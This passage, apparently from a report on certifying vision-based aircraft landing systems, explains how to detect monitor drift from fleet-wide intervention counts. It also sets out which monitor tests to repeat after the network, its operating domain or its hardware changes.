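Slow deterioration, caused by scratched lenses, repainted runways or new buildings in the background, is easier to see across a fleet. Suppose 100 aircraft each make 100 approaches a month, and the monitor normally intervenes on 1 in 1,000. The fleet should have about 10 interventions a month, while a single aircraft has about one every 10 months. If the interventions are independent, 20 or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 290 months, so such a month deserves an investigation.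 The same doubling on a single aircraft would take years to notice.

A fall in the number of interventions can be just as serious. Three or fewer would happen by chance in only about 1 month in 100, so a count that low may mean that the network has improved or that a fault has made the monitor less sensitive. Operators also have to allow for the weather, since one foggy week could double the count even if nothing is wrong.

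### When an update means testing the monitor again

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates a system or its operating conditions change. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar rule at EASA for changes to the hardware or software that runs a network. The developer must analyse the effects and determine which evidence to renew. For a monitor, the answer depends on what it uses:

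| Change | What the applicant should repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network, same ODD | New thresholds and detection tests for any monitor that reads the network's features or uncertainty |
| Wider ODD | The condition checks, and tests in the added region |
| New camera or processor | Image checks, timing, and the analysis of shared parts |
| New monitor software | The proofs, and every test that the change could affect |

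A monitor that compares the aircraft's position with a corridor needs the least new work after retraining, because its rules and inputs stay the same. The applicant should still check it against the new network's errors. Retraining may halve the number of errors but also change their kind, for example from sudden jumps that the monitor always catches to slow drifts that it catches late.

Years of safe landings with the old network do not count as tests of the new one. Before the new network controls a landing, the manufacturer can run it in the background while the old one steers, collect the images the new one gets wrong, and test the monitor on those errors.
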